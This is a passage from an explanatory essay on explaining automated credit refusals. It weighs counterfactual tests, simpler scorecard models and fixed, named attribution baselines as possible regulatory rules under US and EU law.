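If the law required counterfactual tests, lenders would not have to choose an attribution method, since they would only have to run the model on altered applications. But if each listed reason had to reverse the decision when the lender replaced that factor alone with the average of barely approved applicants, the original applicant would have no reasons. Replacing A gives a total of 65 and replacing B gives 60, both below the pass mark. Replacing both gives 75, which passes, so the rule would also have to cover combinations of factors. Disclosing many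 test results could also reveal the model, although in the EU a court or supervisory authority can examine trade secrets without passing all of them on.

Others would require simpler models. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to stop using post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The results of Günther and colleagues partly support simpler models, because explanations become informative once people know a suitable limit on the model's complexity. An expert in the Austrian case wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value the customer got for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. With that information about a scorecard, an applicant could recompute the score and see how any change would affect it.

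This would settle what the model does, and without interactions SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree. But the scorecard shows that simplicity does not determine a baseline, and a ban on complex models could make predictions somewhat less accurate. A less restrictive rule would let lenders keep a complex model if they guarantee limits on its behaviour for inputs close to each applicant's.

The remaining option is to accept several valid reasons, as US law already does. This fits the mathematics best, but it lets the lender choose the most convenient one. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning factor A could compare one applicant with all applicants and the next with barely approved applicants. Each notice might be defensible on its own, but together they would hide how often A leads to refusals.

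Regulators could limit this freedom without declaring one method correct. They could require each lender to choose a method and baseline in advance, use them for every refusal and name the comparison in the notice. An applicant would then read that factor A was the largest shortfall "compared with applicants we narrowly approved", which is a claim someone can check.

The lender could add one tested change that would have led to approval. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. A named comparison and a tested change would help people do this more than a longer list of factors would, provided the lender keeps the exact model version that made the decision so that a regulator or court can repeat the calculation.
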